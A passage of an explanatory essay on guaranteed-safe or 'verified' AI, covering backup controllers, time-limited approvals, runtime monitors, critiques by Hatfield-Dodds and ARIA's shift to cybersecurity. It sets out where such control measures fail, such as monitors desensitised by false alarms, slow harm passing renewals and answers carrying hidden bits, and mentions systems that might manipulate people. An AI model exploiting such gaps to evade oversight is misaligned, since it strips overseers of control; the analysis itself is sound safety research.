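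The world model can be conservative too. Ammann wants models that are sound overapproximations, which means they allow everything that could really happen and probably some things that couldn't. The warehouse's model could assume only that the robot slows by at least 0.4 metres per second every second, instead of by exactly 1. The proof would then hold on the painted floor, but the robot would have to start braking when a person was 13.3 metres away instead of 7.2. In a busy warehouse, it might rarely drive fast.

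Ammann accepts this kind of loss in a much more ambitious example. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it through the membrane of a human cell. This would avoid simulating a whole body, but it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. She says the full system she has in mind is beyond current capabilities.

### A backup that can take over

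The black-box simplex architecture combines an advanced controller that nobody has to understand with a simple backup that people can verify. The verifier only has to check that the backup could still bring the system to safety, and hand control to the backup before that stops being true. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe.

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards the edge of a loading dock. The backup controller can only brake, and it needs 2 metres to stop. If the system makes ten decisions a second, the robot travels 0.2 metres between them. The advanced planner may keep control as long as the backup would still have 2 metres after two more decisions, so the backup takes over once the robot is less than 2.4 metres from the edge. The number of plans the planner considered doesn't matter, because the check covers only the next fifth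 of a second.

Ammann sees this as a reason specifiers may not need a complete definition of safety. With a good backup, a bad plan leads to a few minutes of lost work instead of a robot falling off the dock.

But the backup relies on the world model too. If the floor near the dock is painted and the brakes are half as effective, the robot needs 4 metres to stop and goes over the edge at more than 1 metre per second. The design also needs a safe state to return to, and stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot but not for a ventilator.

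A backup also can't prevent harm that leaves the system recoverable in the sense the verifier checks. Robots that leave pallets across an aisle can still stop safely at every moment, so the backup never takes control from the planner and the fire exit stays blocked. To prevent this, the specifiers would have to include a clear aisle in their definition of a safe state, and they would again face the problem of knowing what to include.

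People also have to make sure their own repairs don't break the backup. In 1982, NASA sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to preserve its ageing battery. Yudkowsky recounts how the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive an update to undo the mistake. NASA never regained contact. A refinement loop therefore shouldn't be able to revise the stop button, or anything else people would need to recover from a bad revision.

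### Approval that expires

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time. When the approval expires, the system must pass verification again, shut down, or switch to a safe mode. In the warehouse, the verifier could approve one shift at a time, starting from where the pallets and robots actually are. Verifying eight hours of operation is easier than verifying a year, but the next proof has to be ready before the shift ends.

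Shorter periods don't by themselves make a long deployment safer. With the earlier error probability of one in a million per step, the guarantee falls from about 99% for one 10,000-step shift to 37% for 100 shifts, the same as under one approval covering all the steps. Shorter periods help if people compare the last shift with the model's predictions and correct the model before the next shift, which can keep an error from lasting all year.

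Harm that builds up slowly can pass every renewal. If a change to a power grid's settings will cause a blackout in three weeks, a verifier that checks one day at a time will approve it at first. The verifier may detect the coming blackout on the twentieth day, but by then it may be too late to prevent it. Frequent renewals also make it tempting to stop checking closely, especially when a refusal means the warehouse does no work that day.

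### Watching for departures from the model

A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows, and switches to a more cautious controller when they differ. This design is best suited to errors that simulation can't reveal. If the monitor measures how quickly each robot slows down, it can detect the slippery floor and restrict the robots' speed until someone has corrected the model.

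Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved how large its error could be. A monitor could check whether the ball behaves differently from what the spring model predicts.

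The warning has to come in time, but a robot detects a slippery floor when it brakes, which may be just after someone has stepped in front of it. The robots could test their brakes on each part of the floor before people arrive, but only if someone has thought that the floor might be a problem. False alarms also add up. If a robot checks its measurements ten times a second and one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, it will stop for no reason about three times in an eight-hour shift. Managers who find this annoying will probably make the monitor less sensitive.

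This kind of monitor detects errors in the world model, not in the specification. When the robot pins a worker at 0.4 metres per second, everything happens as the model predicts, so the monitor detects no error.

### Closed domains and open ones

Ammann presents verified AI as safety engineering for a limited range of problems. She thinks it suits areas where the science is well understood, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and she doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots. The AI systems she has in mind are capable enough to help someone cause large-scale harm, but not to discover and exploit new physics in a simulation. She argues that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that with this one they are at least written down where people can inspect them.

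Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their proposal, objects that its advocates discuss feasibility in closed, well-understood domains, excluding things like natural language, but explain its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Much of that AI works in open domains. He acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different people. He likes the idea of adding formal tools to current practice, but doubts that anyone will manage to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, and wants to see a working demonstration.

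He also thinks runtime monitors are an excellent idea, but that they would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but less of a problem for the design, because the proof holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is.

Ammann wants to contain systems that might manipulate people, among other systems, and another critic asked her how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Part of her approach is to restrict what the system can communicate. If a verifier proves that an answer is correct and that no other answer would be, the system can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. The critic asked how much valuable work has a unique correct answer. A day's delivery schedule usually doesn't. Ammann would allow some choice in such cases and limit how much information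 it can carry, but a choice among 1,024 acceptable schedules can carry up to 10 bits.

The backup, the expiring approval and the monitor tend to support Hatfield-Dodds on feasibility. They work best where people know a safe state, can measure departures from the model, and see the consequences of an action soon after it. None of these conditions holds for an adviser whose advice turns out to be harmful a year later. Ammann's best reply is that closed domains can matter a great deal for open ones. If verified software protects the power grid, it will be harder for an unverified AI system to cause a blackout. But then the importance of the approach depends on how much of the danger passes through systems that people can verify, so the general need for guarantees about AI isn't enough to establish it.

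### ARIA turns to software

ARIA's programme now starts with cybersecurity, but it originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees across business and safety-critical work. Ammann's programme page still describes a drug supply chain project whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how it works.

The programme gives reasons other than Hatfield-Dodds's criticism for its move to cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, writes that AI has advanced faster than he expected, so the work needs to have an effect sooner. He adds that feedback loops are much faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power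 grids and water systems. Ammann still plans to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, including ones with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup.

Still, the choice fits the pattern in how much harm counterexamples do. A program's world model can closely match the real system, since engineers can run the same code in the laboratory as in the field. They can also crash a firewall in a test thousands of times without hurting anyone, as long as the test stays contained. Some evidence also suggests that verified software holds up under attack. Ammann cites an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

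A verified firewall would partly meet Hatfield-Dodds's demand for a demonstration. It could show that AI makes useful software easier to verify, and it would reduce a real danger. It would be weak evidence that people can write an adequate specification for a robot that works among them, and weaker evidence that they can write one for a chatbot. ARIA's decision to start with software doesn't show that such specifications can't be written, because the programme changed direction before it had properly tried to write them.
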